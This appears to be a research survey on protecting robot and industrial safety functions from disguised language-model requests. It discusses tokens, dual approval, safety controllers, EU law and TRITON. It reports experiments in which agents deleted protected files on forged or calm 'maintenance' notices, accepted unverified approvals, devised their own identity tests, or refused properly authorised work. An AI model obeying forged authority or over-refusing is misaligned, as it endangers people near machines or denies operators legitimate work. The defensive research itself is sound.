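The first addition covers the language model's own connection to the machine. When users share one connection, as on Hofmann and colleagues' spray-coating machine, the PLC can't apply different permissions to different people. The site would have to check the speaker's permissions before the command reaches the PLC, or send the speaker's authenticated identity with the command.

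MITRE's *Authorization Enforcement* (2020), an entry in a catalogue of defences for industrial systems, recommends roles because they reduce the work of assigning permissions across many devices. At the robot cell, an operator might be able to start jobs, a technician to request the suspension of an interlock and a supervisor to approve it. Roles alone are coarse because a technician's role is the same every day and on every arm. A mission token can make the permission valid only for arm 3 and only until 15:00 on Tuesday.

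A supervisor override could easily be confused with the safety override sought in a disguised request. Under the standard, a supervisor override temporarily changes what a user may do, but it does not make a fast movement beside an open gate any safer. It should start from the supervisor's own authenticated session, so the words "supervisor override" in a technician's message should have no effect.

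Dual approval helps only if neither person can get the same result alone by another route. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) measures this by finding the smallest number of participants who could together bring about a given outcome. If a technician and a supervisor must both act to suspend the interlock, that number is two. It falls to one if the technician can also switch the interlock off from a maintenance laptop, even though the approval screen still requires two people.

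Chen and colleagues found this kind of gap in OpenCode, a software agent that writes code. Its planning mode restricted ordinary file editing but still allowed general system commands, so one agent working alone could produce the same 537 outcomes as in normal mode. They also distinguish dividing authority from copying it. Adding a third supervisor who can approve a suspension alone makes deception easier, because a dishonest sender has another person to try, while adding one whose approval is always required makes it harder.

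Some industrial products don't provide dual approval. WinCC OA's *IEC 62443 FR*, a compliance table for a supervisory control product, marks both supervisor override and dual approval as "Fail". CIP's *iec62443-4-2-FR-2*, a similar table for an open-source industrial software platform, lists supervisor override as supported, but not dual approval. Both tables cover the corresponding requirements for individual components, so a site could still add a second approval elsewhere in its system, such as in the program that checks mission tokens.

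These controls must not get in the way of an emergency stop. The text of IEC 62443-3-3 from BIS, India's standards body, warns against security measures that could disable essential functions, including emergency procedures. AuthGuard-R normally rejects an action when its clock, registry or network fails, but it still allows a few actions that the site has authorised in advance, such as stopping, releasing a dangerous force or calling for help.

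### The calibration message against the token

The message calls for 1,000 mm/s "for calibration" while the gate is open. Which field it fails depends on what the sender has:

| What accompanies the message | Where it fails |
|---|---|
| No token | Issuer: there is no valid signature |
| The token for arm 3, on Tuesday before 15:00 | Limits: 1,000 mm/s is above 250 mm/s |
| The same token, sent to arm 2 | Robot |
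| The same token, on Wednesday | Expiry |
| The same token, on Tuesday after the job has finished | Nonce and mission identifier: the registry lists the mission as completed |
| The same token and a note that the supervisor has raised the limit | Limits: the note has no authority to change the 250 |

In the second row, the technician really is carrying out an approved calibration, but the request still fails because the supervisor never approved that speed for it.

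If the message is instead a request to suspend the interlock, the token does include that action, but under the approval policy AuthGuard-R waits until two of the three named supervisors have approved the request. A dishonest technician who stays within an approved job, or somebody using that technician's login, could still pass these checks.

The supervisor might also sign a token for a different job, a fast test at 1,000 mm/s with the gate closed. If the token includes "gate closed" as a state guard, the message fails while the gate is open. If the supervisor forgets to include it, as happened with the battery condition, the message passes every authorisation check. The guard-gate rule in the separate safety check would then have to stop the arm.

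## The view that language should not reach safety functions at all

A mission token can authorise a planner to suspend an interlock, but engineers who specialise in functional safety, which deals with protective control systems, would usually object that no token should do so. They prefer a design in which the planner may request motion but has no command that changes an emergency stop, a speed monitor or an interlock. A separate safety controller enforces the limits, and nothing from a conversation can alter its program or settings.

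If language cannot reach the safety functions, a disguised request can achieve very little. Even if the planner treats a false calibration request as genuine, the worst it can do is command a movement that the safety controller will stop.

Nine government agencies from seven countries, including the US cybersecurity agency CISA, give similar advice in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which covers the systems that run physical equipment. The document advises that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" there, because they can invent plausible falsehoods and may be too unreliable for critical decisions. The guidance is voluntary, addresses operators of critical infrastructure, and does not ban language models from control. It recommends limiting active control by AI unless a human is in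 the loop, and keeping a way to fall back on conventional automation or manual operation.

### A separate controller for safety

In a typical robot cell, the ordinary controller receives the planner's commands and drives the arm. The safety controller works alongside it:

1. The gate switch, the emergency stop and the joint sensors send it their signals, usually over two channels each.
2. It compares the channels. If they disagree, it treats the disagreement as a fault and stops the arm.
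3. It calculates the arm's actual speed and compares it with the limit for the current mode.
4. If the arm breaks the limit, it removes the motors' power and the brakes engage.

The ordinary controller can read the safety controller's status but can't write anything to the safety controller. The planner can therefore still find out that the gate is open.

Because the safety controller measures speed at the joints, it also catches errors that a check on the planner's command would miss. Suppose the planner correctly commands 200 mm/s and a fault in the ordinary controller moves the arm at 1,000 mm/s. The command check would approve the request, but the speed monitor would still stop the arm.

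Functional-safety engineers also expect a figure for how often a protective system fails. A common target for robots, performance level d in the standard ISO 13849-1, allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. Engineers support that figure with the failure rates of the components, the redundancy between channels and the share of faults that self-tests detect. They have no comparable method for a language model. To support the same figure by testing alone, at the 95 per cent confidence level, they would need about 3 million hours without a failure, or some 340 years for one arm. Even that result would be little evidence of safety against an attacker, who can search for the inputs on which the model fails.

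This is a strong argument against making a language model the last safeguard, but a model could still be useful earlier on the path, where refusing a bad request could prevent a stoppage at the site.

The main international standard for industrial robots treats each of these protections as a distinct safety function. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), which engineers cite as ISO 10218-1:2025, has separate clauses for the emergency stop, speed-limit monitoring, the enabling function and the interlock that prevents an unexpected restart. It covers the robot, while a second part covers the complete cell, including the protection of people during maintenance and repair. According to RoboticsTomorrow's *Updated ISO 10218* (2025), the revision states functional-safety requirements that the earlier edition only implied. The revision also adds cybersecurity requirements where they affect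 the robot's safety.

The same standard has clauses on setting the parameters of safety functions and on limiting motion through software. On a modern robot, an engineer often loads the speed limit and the forbidden zones from a computer. If a site lets an AI agent operate the software used to load these settings, language reaches the safety functions even though the planner has no command to change them. The separation therefore has to cover the engineer's computer as well as the planner.

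### Mode selectors and enabling devices

Maintenance crews still need to suspend some safeguards, and robot makers provide operating modes for this. In automatic mode, the arm runs its programs at full speed behind a closed gate. In manual mode, a technician can work inside the cell with the gate open, under a different set of safeguards.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, sets out what changing modes must do. A machine whose modes need different protective measures must have a selector that can be locked in each position. The selected mode overrides every other mode, but never the emergency stop. If the machine has to run with a guard open or a protective device disabled, the selector must also meet four conditions at once:

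| Condition | What it could mean for the guarded arm |
|---|---|
| Disable all other control modes | The planner can no longer move the arm |
| Allow hazardous functions only through controls that need sustained action | The arm moves only while the technician holds a control |
| Allow them only at reduced risk, without hazards from linked sequences | The speed monitor enforces a low limit, and one movement doesn't trigger the next |
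| Prevent anyone from setting them off by acting on a sensor | A hand passing a part detector doesn't start the arm |

If a machine can't meet all four, the selector must activate other measures that make the work area safe.

The first condition matters most for disguised requests, because it removes the planner from control when somebody is likely to be near the arm. ISO 10218 has a related safety function called single-point-of-control, which stops two sources from commanding the robot at once. IDEC, a maker of industrial switches, lists a new section on local control, remote control and single-point-of-control among the changes in the standard's 2025 revision.

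The sustained action normally comes from a three-position enabling device, a spring-loaded switch on the teach pendant or in a separate grip. When the technician releases it, the arm can't move. A light squeeze to the middle position permits movement, though the technician must still press another control to start it. A hard squeeze to the third position stops the arm again, because a frightened person may clench the hand instead of letting go. The technician then has to release the switch completely before the arm can move again.

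An enabling device has a switch that a person must squeeze by hand, so no message can operate it. But the device mainly protects the person holding it, and a careless or dishonest technician could hold it while a colleague is within the robot's reach. A site can reduce that risk by giving everyone in the cell an enabling device and letting the robot move only while all of them are holding theirs.

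In manual mode, the safety controller enforces the 250 mm/s limit regardless of the programmed speed. Some robots also have a faster manual mode for testing finished programs, but a technician has to select this mode separately.

With these protections, the calibration message has different effects in different modes:

- In automatic mode with the gate closed, the planner can run the arm at 1,000 mm/s. Nobody should be inside.
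- If somebody opens the gate in automatic mode, the interlock stops the arm. Under the Machinery Regulation, a guard must also stay locked until the danger has passed if a person could otherwise reach the arm before it stops.
- In manual mode with the gate open, the arm does not respond to the planner at all.

If the sender asks the planner to suspend the interlock, the planner can only reply that it has no such function and direct the sender to the selector. An honest technician can turn its key, but a remote attacker can't unless the site has replaced the key with software.

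The Machinery Regulation allows a site to make that replacement if the new selection method restricts certain functions to certain categories of operator, as an access code would. A code a technician types on the pendant may work well, but one the planner can read from a stored note or enter itself would bring back the problem the separation was meant to solve.

### How process plants manage a bypass

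The maintenance problem is harder in a chemical plant, which often can't stop the whole process to test one sensor. Many plants have a safety instrumented system, a separate set of sensors, controllers and valves that shuts the process down when, for example, the pressure gets too high. Technicians testing one of these sensors may have to bypass the shutdown that depends on it.

Schneider Electric's *Triconex Cybersecurity* identifies IEC 61511 as the functional-safety standard for these systems. The standard permits a plant to keep running with a safety device in bypass only if a hazard analysis has shown that substitute measures provide enough protection. In practice, the procedure for recalibrating a pressure sensor on a reactor might go like this:

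1. **Reason.** The technician records which sensor needs work, why, and which shutdown will be unavailable.
2. **Approval.** A supervisor who is not doing the work checks the hazard analysis and signs.
3. **Substitute protection.** An operator watches a second gauge and stands ready to close the feed valve by hand, and the plant lowers the feed rate.
4. **Time limit.** The bypass ends after a stated number of hours, and the control room displays it for as long as it lasts.
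5. **Restoration.** The technician removes the bypass and tests the shutdown, and a second person confirms in the log that it works.

The time limit matters because the risk grows with the length of the bypass. Suppose the shutdown fails once in every 1,000 emergencies when it is in service. If the plant bypasses it for 8 hours a year without any substitute, it is unavailable about 0.09 per cent of the time, and the chance that it fails in an emergency rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1.9 in 1,000. If the crew forgets to remove the bypass for 30 days, the chance rises to about 83 in 1,000, so one forgotten bypass adds far more risk than dozens of properly managed tests.

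Functional-safety engineers accept a bypass that follows this kind of procedure, but they object to one that a request can switch on directly. A language model could fill in the form, find the relevant hazard analysis and remind the crew when the bypass is about to expire. A digital approval, such as a mission token, could replace the paper signature. A person would still operate the bypass switch, with a key or an engineering account that the planner cannot use.

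### The TRITON intrusion

In 2017, intruders used malware to tamper with a safety instrumented system at a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. The plant used Schneider Electric's Triconex Tricon safety controllers. Researchers called the malware TRITON, and the US government called it HatMan. No language model was involved, but the case tests the claim that attackers can't reach a separate safety controller.

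The Tricon safety controller has a physical key switch, which engineers turn to PROGRAM to load new logic and to RUN for normal operation. *Ethernet Vulnerabilities in Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS)*, from the industrial security company Dragos, notes that advisers widely recommend RUN to prevent manipulation of the system. The switch is thus meant to stop anyone from changing the safety logic over the network unless someone at the controller has turned the key to PROGRAM.

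*Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B)*, an advisory from ICS-CERT, the US government's team for industrial control systems, states that the malware needed unrestricted access to the safety network and a key switch set to PROGRAM, the service position. The switch must therefore have been in PROGRAM on any controller where the malware delivered its payload. Somebody had either left it there or turned it there for work that coincided with the intrusion.

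FireEye, the security company that investigated, reported that some of the plant's safety controllers entered a failed-safe state and automatically shut down the process after application code failed a validation check between redundant processors. FireEye judged with moderate confidence that the intruders had caused the shutdown by accident while developing a way to do physical damage.

The case has limited relevance to disguised maintenance requests. The intruders did not have to persuade anyone to suspend the protection, because the key was already in the position that allowed changes. Even a site whose planner refuses every bypass request could be exposed if a technician had left an interlock off after the last repair. The case provides no evidence of how often language models accept such requests, or whether better models would have helped.

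The engineers reply that the plant failed to use the separation properly, and that the remedy is to enforce it. In its 2017 alert, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommended an alarm on operator stations whenever a key switch is in PROGRAM, and told plants to remove and secure the key. Schneider Electric's *Legacy Triconex Product Vulnerabilities* (2020) repeats the alarm advice and tells customers to keep safety systems on isolated networks. The engineers can add that the redundant processors stopped the process without having to recognise an attack.

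That reply is mostly right, but the shutdown supports it less than it may seem to. If FireEye was correct, a more careful intruder might not have triggered the shutdown. Dragos also found defects in the Tricon's network modules that an attacker could exploit even with the key switch correctly set to RUN, either to disrupt the controller or to prepare for a later change to its logic. It warned that other safety controllers with add-on network modules were likely to have similar weaknesses.

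Robot mode selectors handle a forgotten service position better than the Tricon's key does. An arm left in manual mode is slow and moves only while somebody holds the enabling device, so the crew will notice as soon as they try to resume production. A Tricon left in PROGRAM keeps protecting the process, which is presumably why operators need an alarm to notice it. Sites that have a choice should prefer a service position that restricts the machine over one that only unlocks it. For an interlock bypass, that could mean limiting the arm to 250 mm/s until the interlock is back on.

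### What European law requires

The Machinery Regulation, which will replace the 2006 Machinery Directive, turns much of this view into legal duties for manufacturers. Its requirements become mandatory on 20 January 2027, according to the *Guide to the Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2023) by Pilz, a maker of safety equipment.

Its rule on safety functions comes close to barring changes to them through conversation. The manufacturer sets the limits of these functions in its risk assessment. After that, neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules if the change could create a hazardous situation, including while the machine is learning. Control systems must also withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that could lead to a hazardous situation. A technician employed at the site may not be a third party, but the rule about settings also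 covers operators.

The requirements on corruption and records apply to software, data and hardware:

- Connecting another device, directly or remotely, must not lead to a hazardous situation. A language-model server that sends commands to a robot would presumably count as such a device.
- The manufacturer must identify the software and data that are critical for compliance with the safety requirements, and protect them against accidental or intentional corruption. Hardware that gives access to critical software needs similar protection.
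- The machine must be able to report at any time which software it needs to operate safely.
- The machine must collect evidence of any intervention in its software or any change to its configuration, whether legitimate or not.
- The tracing log must record interventions and the versions of safety software that anyone uploads after the machine's sale or first use. It must be available for five years after each upload.

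Recording legitimate changes is useful because a disguised request may look legitimate when somebody carries it out. Investigators could later compare the log with the maintenance schedule and find a change that doesn't match any job. CISA recommends logging an AI system under its own identity, separate from those of users and ordinary machines, which would also show whether the planner or a technician made the change. But a log doesn't stop the arm, and the regulation limits the five-year log to proving compliance when a national authority makes a reasoned request. A site that wants to review its bypasses every week will therefore probably need its own records.

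Machines with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can act with some autonomy must also stay within their defined task and movement space, and their software-based safety systems must keep data on safety-related decisions for a year. It isn't obvious that a robot with a fixed language model falls into this category, since the model's weights don't change during use, although its stored notes may.

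The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a July 2026 amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, takes machinery out of most of the AI Act's direct requirements. In exchange, the European Commission must add equivalent requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The amendment does not change the January 2027 date. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, by EUROGIP, a French body that follows occupational safety in Europe, notes that the stated aim is to reorganise the obligations without removing them, and that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

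The amendment may also give manufacturers a legal reason to keep planners away from safety functions. It defines a safety component as one intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or one whose failure endangers them. AI that only assists users or automates work doesn't perform a safety function merely because it is inside a machine. If an independent controller enforces every limit, a manufacturer can argue that the planner's failure endangers nobody and that the planner is not a safety component. That argument would be much harder to make if the planner could switch off the gate interlock.

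## Whether the wording of a command can reveal the disguise

Supporters of model judgement and supporters of state checks disagree about how much a careful reader can learn from a message alone. In the experiments, the answer differs between bypass requests, authority claims and ordinary-looking commands.

Most experiments on this question used chat models or software agents, which work with files, accounts and documents. One study tested robot planners in a simulated hospital room, and another tested commands to industrial machines without executing them.

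### The same command in two states

The earlier proof by Taukoor and colleagues shows that when the same command should be allowed in one situation and blocked in another, a filter that reads only the text can't be right in both. The proof gives no estimate of how many real commands are like this.

Taukoor and colleagues also tested four language models on 15 such pairs of cases from a filling station, a mixing tank and a safety door. In one pair, the command "set machine speed to 350 RPM" is acceptable when the door is shut and unacceptable when it is 40 per cent open. In 12 of the pairs, including this one, the two states differed in a single value. The models first received the command alone, then with the machine's rules, and finally with both the rules and the machine state. They had to answer "allow" or "deny", and a pair counted as correct only if both answers were right.

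| Model | Pairs correct from text | With rules added | With rules and state added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0 of 15 | 0 | 4 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 of 15 | 0 | 13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 of 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1 of 15 | 1 | 11 |

The three successes without state were luck, because the models had received identical prompts for both halves of the pair and their answers happened to vary in the right direction between calls.

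Adding the rules alone did not help, because a model can't apply a rule about an open door without information about whether the door is open. Adding the state helped three of the four models. To check that the models were using the state, Taukoor and colleagues swapped the two states in each pair, which reversed the correct answers. Mistral Small then got 14 pairs right and Qwen 11, about the same as before. Llama 3.1 8B denied 94 per cent of cases even when given the state, so supplying the missing fact doesn't guarantee that a model will use it.

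Accuracy figures alone would have hidden this. The full test had 50 cases, 33 unsafe and 17 safe. With text alone, Mistral Small denied every command and scored 66 per cent, while Mistral 7B allowed every command and scored 34 per cent. Neither model could tell a safe case from an unsafe one, but a buyer comparing the scores might conclude that Mistral Small, the larger model, was much better at judging safety. With 33 safe cases and 17 unsafe ones, Mistral 7B would have had the higher score.

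When the models had the rules but not the state, Qwen gave no usable verdict in 37 of the 50 cases and Llama in 15. Some of the saved replies mentioned the missing values, so some models may have detected the gap. But the required answer format left no room for a question, so these failures can't be counted as deliberate caution. A robot planner in this situation should request the gate's position from a trusted source.

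### Requests that mention the safeguard

The wording of a request to bypass a safeguard gives a model more clues. Taukoor and colleagues wrote 87 such requests, 10 commands that claimed approval without evidence, 35 that asked for a value outside the permitted range, and 28 whose safety depended on an interlock. Another 49 commands were harmless if the guards were in place and the other conditions for the job were met. The researchers gave the text of all 209 commands to two content filters, Llama-Guard 3 and Granite Guardian 3.

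| Commands | Flagged by Llama-Guard 3 | Flagged by Granite Guardian 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 87 bypass requests | 53 (61%) | 85 (98%) |
| 10 authority claims | 1 (10%) | 7 (70%) |
| 35 out-of-range values | 4 (11%) | 27 (77%) |
| 28 interlock-dependent commands | 0 | 12 (43%) |
| 49 harmless commands | 2 (4%) | 26 (53%) |

Llama-Guard 3 missed 34 bypass requests and nine of the ten authority claims. Granite Guardian 3 missed only two bypass requests and three authority claims, but it flagged more than half of the harmless commands. It flagged the interlock-dependent commands less often than the harmless ones, so its flags were no use as a warning about machine state. Some of the "harmless" commands would be dangerous in another state, so not every flag on them was a mistake, but the filter had no way to distinguish those commands from the rest.

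The general-purpose models did better on bypass requests. Mistral 7B, a small model with no special training for the task, could recognise many of them from the text alone. It denied 64 of the 87 bypass requests and none of the 49 harmless commands, but it also denied none of the ten authority claims. Mistral Small denied everything until it received the rules, after which it denied 85 bypass requests, nine authority claims and 18 harmless commands.

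Another test used Mistral 7B as a translator, which turns an operator's sentence into a proposed change to the machine. Without a safety instruction, it proposed an action for 123 of the 132 bypass, authority and out-of-range commands, and explicitly refused only one. Taukoor and colleagues then told it to refuse out-of-range or otherwise unsafe actions, and that refusing a safe command would be an error:

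| Commands | Action proposed without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 35 out-of-range values | 30 | 7 |
| 87 bypass requests | 83 | 66 |
| 10 authority claims | 10 | 10 |
| 49 harmless commands | 48 | 49 |

The instruction worked well for out-of-range values because the translator had the permitted ranges. It did not worsen results on the harmless commands, but the translator still proposed an action for three-quarters of the bypass requests and for every authority claim. The test recorded only whether the translator proposed an action, not whether that action would have disabled the safeguard.

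These results support using a model as an early screen for explicit bypass requests, but they don't show that it could tell a false maintenance request from a real one. All 87 bypass requests count as hazardous, and the set contains no approved suspensions. Taukoor and colleagues also don't report separate results for requests with maintenance wording.

The evidence has other limits, which affect the percentages but not the proof. The researchers wrote the commands and most of the machine rules, and only the filling station's rules came from a real controller. The first author labelled the bypass requests and authority claims, and a second person with industrial experience checked them. The study used small open models with 7 to 24 billion parameters, and newer, larger models would probably recognise more of the bypass requests. No command ran on real or simulated equipment.

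### How much the choice of words matters

*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026) tested much newer models, though as software agents with a tool for deleting files. In the main experiments, the agent's stored notes included a forged notice ordering a deletion and a genuine record that a project folder must be preserved. The agent's commands went to a simulated system, so no real files were at risk.

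With one fixed wording of the forged notice, vulnerable models deleted files in 40 to 100 per cent of trials. Leong then used 50 different wordings on 29 endpoints, meaning models as a particular online service supplied them. The average fell, but by how much depends on what counts as a deletion:

| The trial counts if the agent tries to delete | Average across endpoints | Endpoints above 5% |
|---|---|---|
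| The protected folder, by name | 1.2% | 4 of 29 |
| The protected folder, or a larger folder that contains it | 12.9% | 13 of 29 |
| Anything at all | 20.2% | 16 of 29 |

Leong chose the first rule before collecting the data and the second after seeing them. Choosing a rule in advance is normally a reason to prefer it, but the first rule misses cases in which the agent would have deleted the protected folder along with everything around it. The third rule gives an upper bound because it also counts deletions elsewhere. A robot test could repeat the first rule's mistake by counting commands that switch off the interlock on gate 3 but not commands that switch off every interlock in the cell.

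The gap between fixed and varied wording is also hard to interpret because the fixed notice named the protected folder and none of the 50 varied ones did. Agents given the varied notices had to choose a target themselves, which may explain part of the fall.

#### Permissive and restrictive instructions

The agent's standing instructions also matter. Leong compared a permissive version, which told the agent to consult its notes and did not prohibit deletion, with a restrictive version, which allowed only reading and prohibited deletion. Leong tested five models with both versions, using the fixed notice and new ones, in 200 trials for each combination.

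The clearest result was for OpenAI's o4-mini. With the fixed notice, it deleted files in 96 per cent of trials under permissive instructions and 40.5 per cent under restrictive ones. With new notices, it never deleted files under either set of instructions. None of the five models made a deletion call when the instructions were restrictive and the notices were new. But three of the five already had rates at or near zero, so their results are little evidence of the instructions' effect.

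In a larger test, 15 models with restrictive instructions received 50 new notices ten times each. They tried to delete files in 132 of 7,500 trials (1.8 per cent), and GPT-4.1-mini accounted for 120 of the 132. That rate is low, and a site should state its prohibitions clearly, but the result also depended on how the software arranged the messages. With a different arrangement, GPT-4.1-mini's rate on the same notices fell from 28.8 to 5.2 per cent, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's rose from 19.2 to 54.8 per cent. A site that changes its prompt builder would therefore have to test its planner again.

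#### Models that never obeyed explicit false authority

Some models are much harder to deceive. Anthropic's models deleted nothing in more than 2,400 trials with explicit false claims of authority. Strengthening the claims through five levels had no effect in 300 further trials on two models. This is good evidence that a model can recognise this kind of disguise.

But endpoints that never complied with one style of deception sometimes complied with another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied in 69.3 per cent of trials when the instruction appeared among ordinary tasks. GPT-5.5 ignored notices with conspicuous signs of authority or urgency, yet it complied in 80.7 per cent of trials with a calm maintenance notice that claimed prior approval, and in 84 per cent with a calm request that described the deletion as routine maintenance and claimed no authority. Several other endpoints, including Gemini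 3.7 Flash, never complied with any rewording that Leong tried on them.

Of these results, GPT-5.5's come closest to the case of a disguised maintenance request. They suggest that the model had learned to reject requests in the style of an obvious forgery, which a careful sender would avoid. They don't show that the word "maintenance" made it comply, because there was no matching calm request without a maintenance reason for comparison. The claimed approval wasn't necessary, since the request worked slightly better without it.

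A model may also refuse for reasons other than good judgement. In one message arrangement, Gemini 3 Flash Preview carried out none of 50 deletions that the user had properly authorised. Its refusal of every forged notice in that arrangement is therefore not evidence that it recognised them as forged.

#### Does a model that notices the deception stop?

A model might recognise a forged notice and obey it anyway. The first version of Leong's study reported that GPT-4.1-mini did this almost every time, but the October 2026 revision withdraws that reading. The original scoring searched for certain words, and it counted a reply that found no sign of a fabricated claim as a detection. In a repeat of the experiment, two other language models judged the full replies, and none of the 150 led both to conclude that GPT-4.1-mini had treated the claim as false.

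In a further run with ten endpoints, the two judges classified 2,508 replies as doubting the forged notice, and the agent still deleted files in only 25 of them. Agents that doubted the notice therefore usually left the files alone, but getting a model to doubt the right messages is harder. GPT-4.1-mini deleted files in all 150 trials without an instruction to inspect the notice, in 6 with one version of that instruction, and in all 150 with a longer version that ended by telling it to proceed with the user's request.

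An instruction to look for forgeries can also make a model suspicious of honest notes. Leong told the same endpoints to inspect a neutral maintenance note that asked for nothing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 expressed suspicion in all 150 trials, Claude Sonnet 5 in 101, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and o3 in none. Without the instruction to inspect, GPT-4.1-mini responded to this note by deleting files in 84 of 150 trials and GPT-4.1-nano in 79, although nobody had asked them to. The other eight endpoints never did.

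An attacker who can try many wordings has a further advantage. In one experiment, an automated attacker needed at most 50 attempts to find a message that defeated the strongest single prompt defence on GPT-4.1-mini. The same kind of attacker made 900 attempts on Claude Sonnet 5 without success. A dishonest technician at a robot cell might attract attention after a few failures, but could practise on the same model elsewhere first.

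Leong's figures are best read as results for particular services on particular days. The study accessed the models through an institutional gateway, which reported their names but could not prove which version had answered. GPT-5.4's figure fell from 100 per cent in July to zero in August, but the test script had also changed. No code or data accompany the revised study, so other researchers can't yet check the counts.

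### Claims of identity and approval

One of Leong's smaller experiments compared two ways to persuade a model, giving a reason and claiming permission. A user asked three models to delete something their instructions prohibited them from deleting, and only the stored note varied between conditions. The models made no deletions in 150 trials when the note gave an operational reason, but made 53 when it claimed that the agent's permissions had been temporarily raised. GPT-4.1-mini made 50 of those deletions, GPT-5.1 made three and GPT-5.5 made none.

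This result suggests that telling a robot with a firm rule against suspending interlocks that "the sensor needs calibration" may be less dangerous than falsely telling it that the rule no longer applies. The evidence comes from one experiment with one prohibited action, and nearly all the effect came from one older model. Still, it shows why a test of disguised maintenance should vary the stated reason separately from the claim that the rule no longer applies.

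#### Tests that the model writes itself

A planner that doubts a technician's identity might ask some technical questions. *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* reports what five chat models did when a user claimed to be one of their developers. All five replied that they could not accept the bare claim. The user then asked each model to devise a test of the claim:

- Claude refused, because it had nothing reliable to check the answers against.
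- ChatGPT asked questions but maintained that good answers would show knowledge and not identity.
- Qwen, Mistral and Llama wrote a test, marked the answers and accepted the user as a developer.

The user never supplied a credential. In the last three cases, the same model wrote the questions, decided what counted as a good answer and announced the result. Public technical information was enough to pass.

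Asking technical questions would be a poor way to check a maintenance technician. A dishonest technician who works on a joint sensor every day would be among the people best able to answer questions about it. Harder questions wouldn't help, since they would still test knowledge of the machine and not permission to suspend its interlock.

None of the three gave the user new access afterwards. The study involved only conversation, with no tools or robots. It reports one outcome for each model, so it shows that this failure can happen but not how often.

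#### Notes that say an action is approved

Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, examined a related problem in software agents, where one model passes a note about approval to another that decides whether to proceed. The test used 40 risky actions, such as granting a contractor access to a system, that would be acceptable only with genuine approval. Each action came with no claim of approval, a claim marked as unverified, the same claim without the mark, or a claim marked as verified. These are the approval rates for five of the eleven models:

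| Deciding model | No claim | Marked unverified | No mark | Marked verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.3% | 5.2% | 60.1% | 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 75.1% | 8.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.5% | 6.0% | 98.5% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.0% | 48.0% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 91.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first four models were much more cautious when the note said that nobody had verified the approval. Without that warning, they treated a claim of approval that didn't mention verification almost the same as a verified one. Mistral 7B approved everything that came with a claim of approval, however the claim was marked.

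Wording can reveal that an approval is doubtful, but only if someone honest has written a warning and it is not lost along the way. A dishonest sender would leave it out. Ordinary software may also lose it. Five models that compressed notes for storage dropped the warning's meaning in 36 to 90 per cent of cases. When a note containing a warning passed through a summariser and one of these compressors, the three models that decided whether to approve actions approved 57 to 81 per cent of the risky ones, compared with at most 5 per cent when the warning was intact.

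Telling the deciding model to accept only verified approvals removed the problem for Qwen2.5 7B and 14B but made it worse for the 1.5B version. Llama 3.1 8B began to reject many safe actions even when the note said that their approval was verified. The word "verified" in a note is no harder to forge than the word "approved". Hu recommends keeping the verification status as separate data attached to the claim.

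### Instructions in professional language

A false instruction may also be hidden in a manual or a work order, where it can be worded in the language of the trade. In *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks*, Pai (2026) tested hidden instructions on software agents that answered questions about financial, legal and general documents. Some documents contained a crude order to ignore previous instructions. Others contained planted text that sounded like part of the document and led towards a false conclusion.

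Claude Haiku 4.5 followed none of the crude orders but 14.4 per cent of the professional-sounding ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash followed more of the crude orders (38.9 per cent) than of the professional-sounding ones (21.1 per cent). Professional language is therefore not always the better disguise, but a model's success in resisting crude orders is a poor guide to how it will handle plausible ones.

Pai compared five defences that change only the text the model receives, and added Llama Guard 4, a content filter. The figures are the share of trials in which the agent followed the professional-sounding text:

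| Defence | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4% | 22.2% | 21.1% |
| Mark the document as untrusted | 6.7% | 23.3% | 20.0% |
| Repeat the task after the document | 8.9% | 22.2% | 20.0% |
| Mark it and repeat the task | 4.4% | 20.0% | 13.3% |
| Rewrite it in neutral language | 4.4% | 10.0% | 3.3% |
| Rewrite it and mark it | 3.3% | 10.0% | 5.6% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 11.1% | 24.4% | 20.0% |

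Rewriting the document looked like the best simple defence for short documents written for the test, since it removed much of the planted text's tone of authority. *PARSE* (Pai, 2026) repeated the comparison with extracts from 122 real documents, including company filings, regulations and reports on computer outages. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the planted text in 25.4 per cent of cases without a defence and 24.6 per cent after rewriting, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Rewriting also reduced the share of legitimate tasks the agent completed from 91.8 to 82.8 per cent.

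A more elaborate method, which scored each sentence and checked that the rewritten text kept the facts, reduced the rate to 15.6 per cent. That reduction was not statistically significant once Pai corrected for the number of defences compared. A language model wrote the planted instructions and no person had checked them, so even the test on real documents was partly artificial.

Neither set included robot service manuals. Manuals would probably be harder to clean because they consist largely of instructions, some of which tell the reader to suspend a safeguard. A program that softened every firm instruction would damage genuine procedures as well as false ones.

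### Harmful instructions to a hospital robot

*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) provides the broadest comparison of robot planners. It tested 72 language models on 270 harmful instructions for a robot in a simulated patient room. The robot had 11 skills, such as moving to a place and picking up an object. The instructions fell into nine categories of 30, including physical abuse, theft of supplies, delaying an emergency response and unauthorised changes to medical devices.

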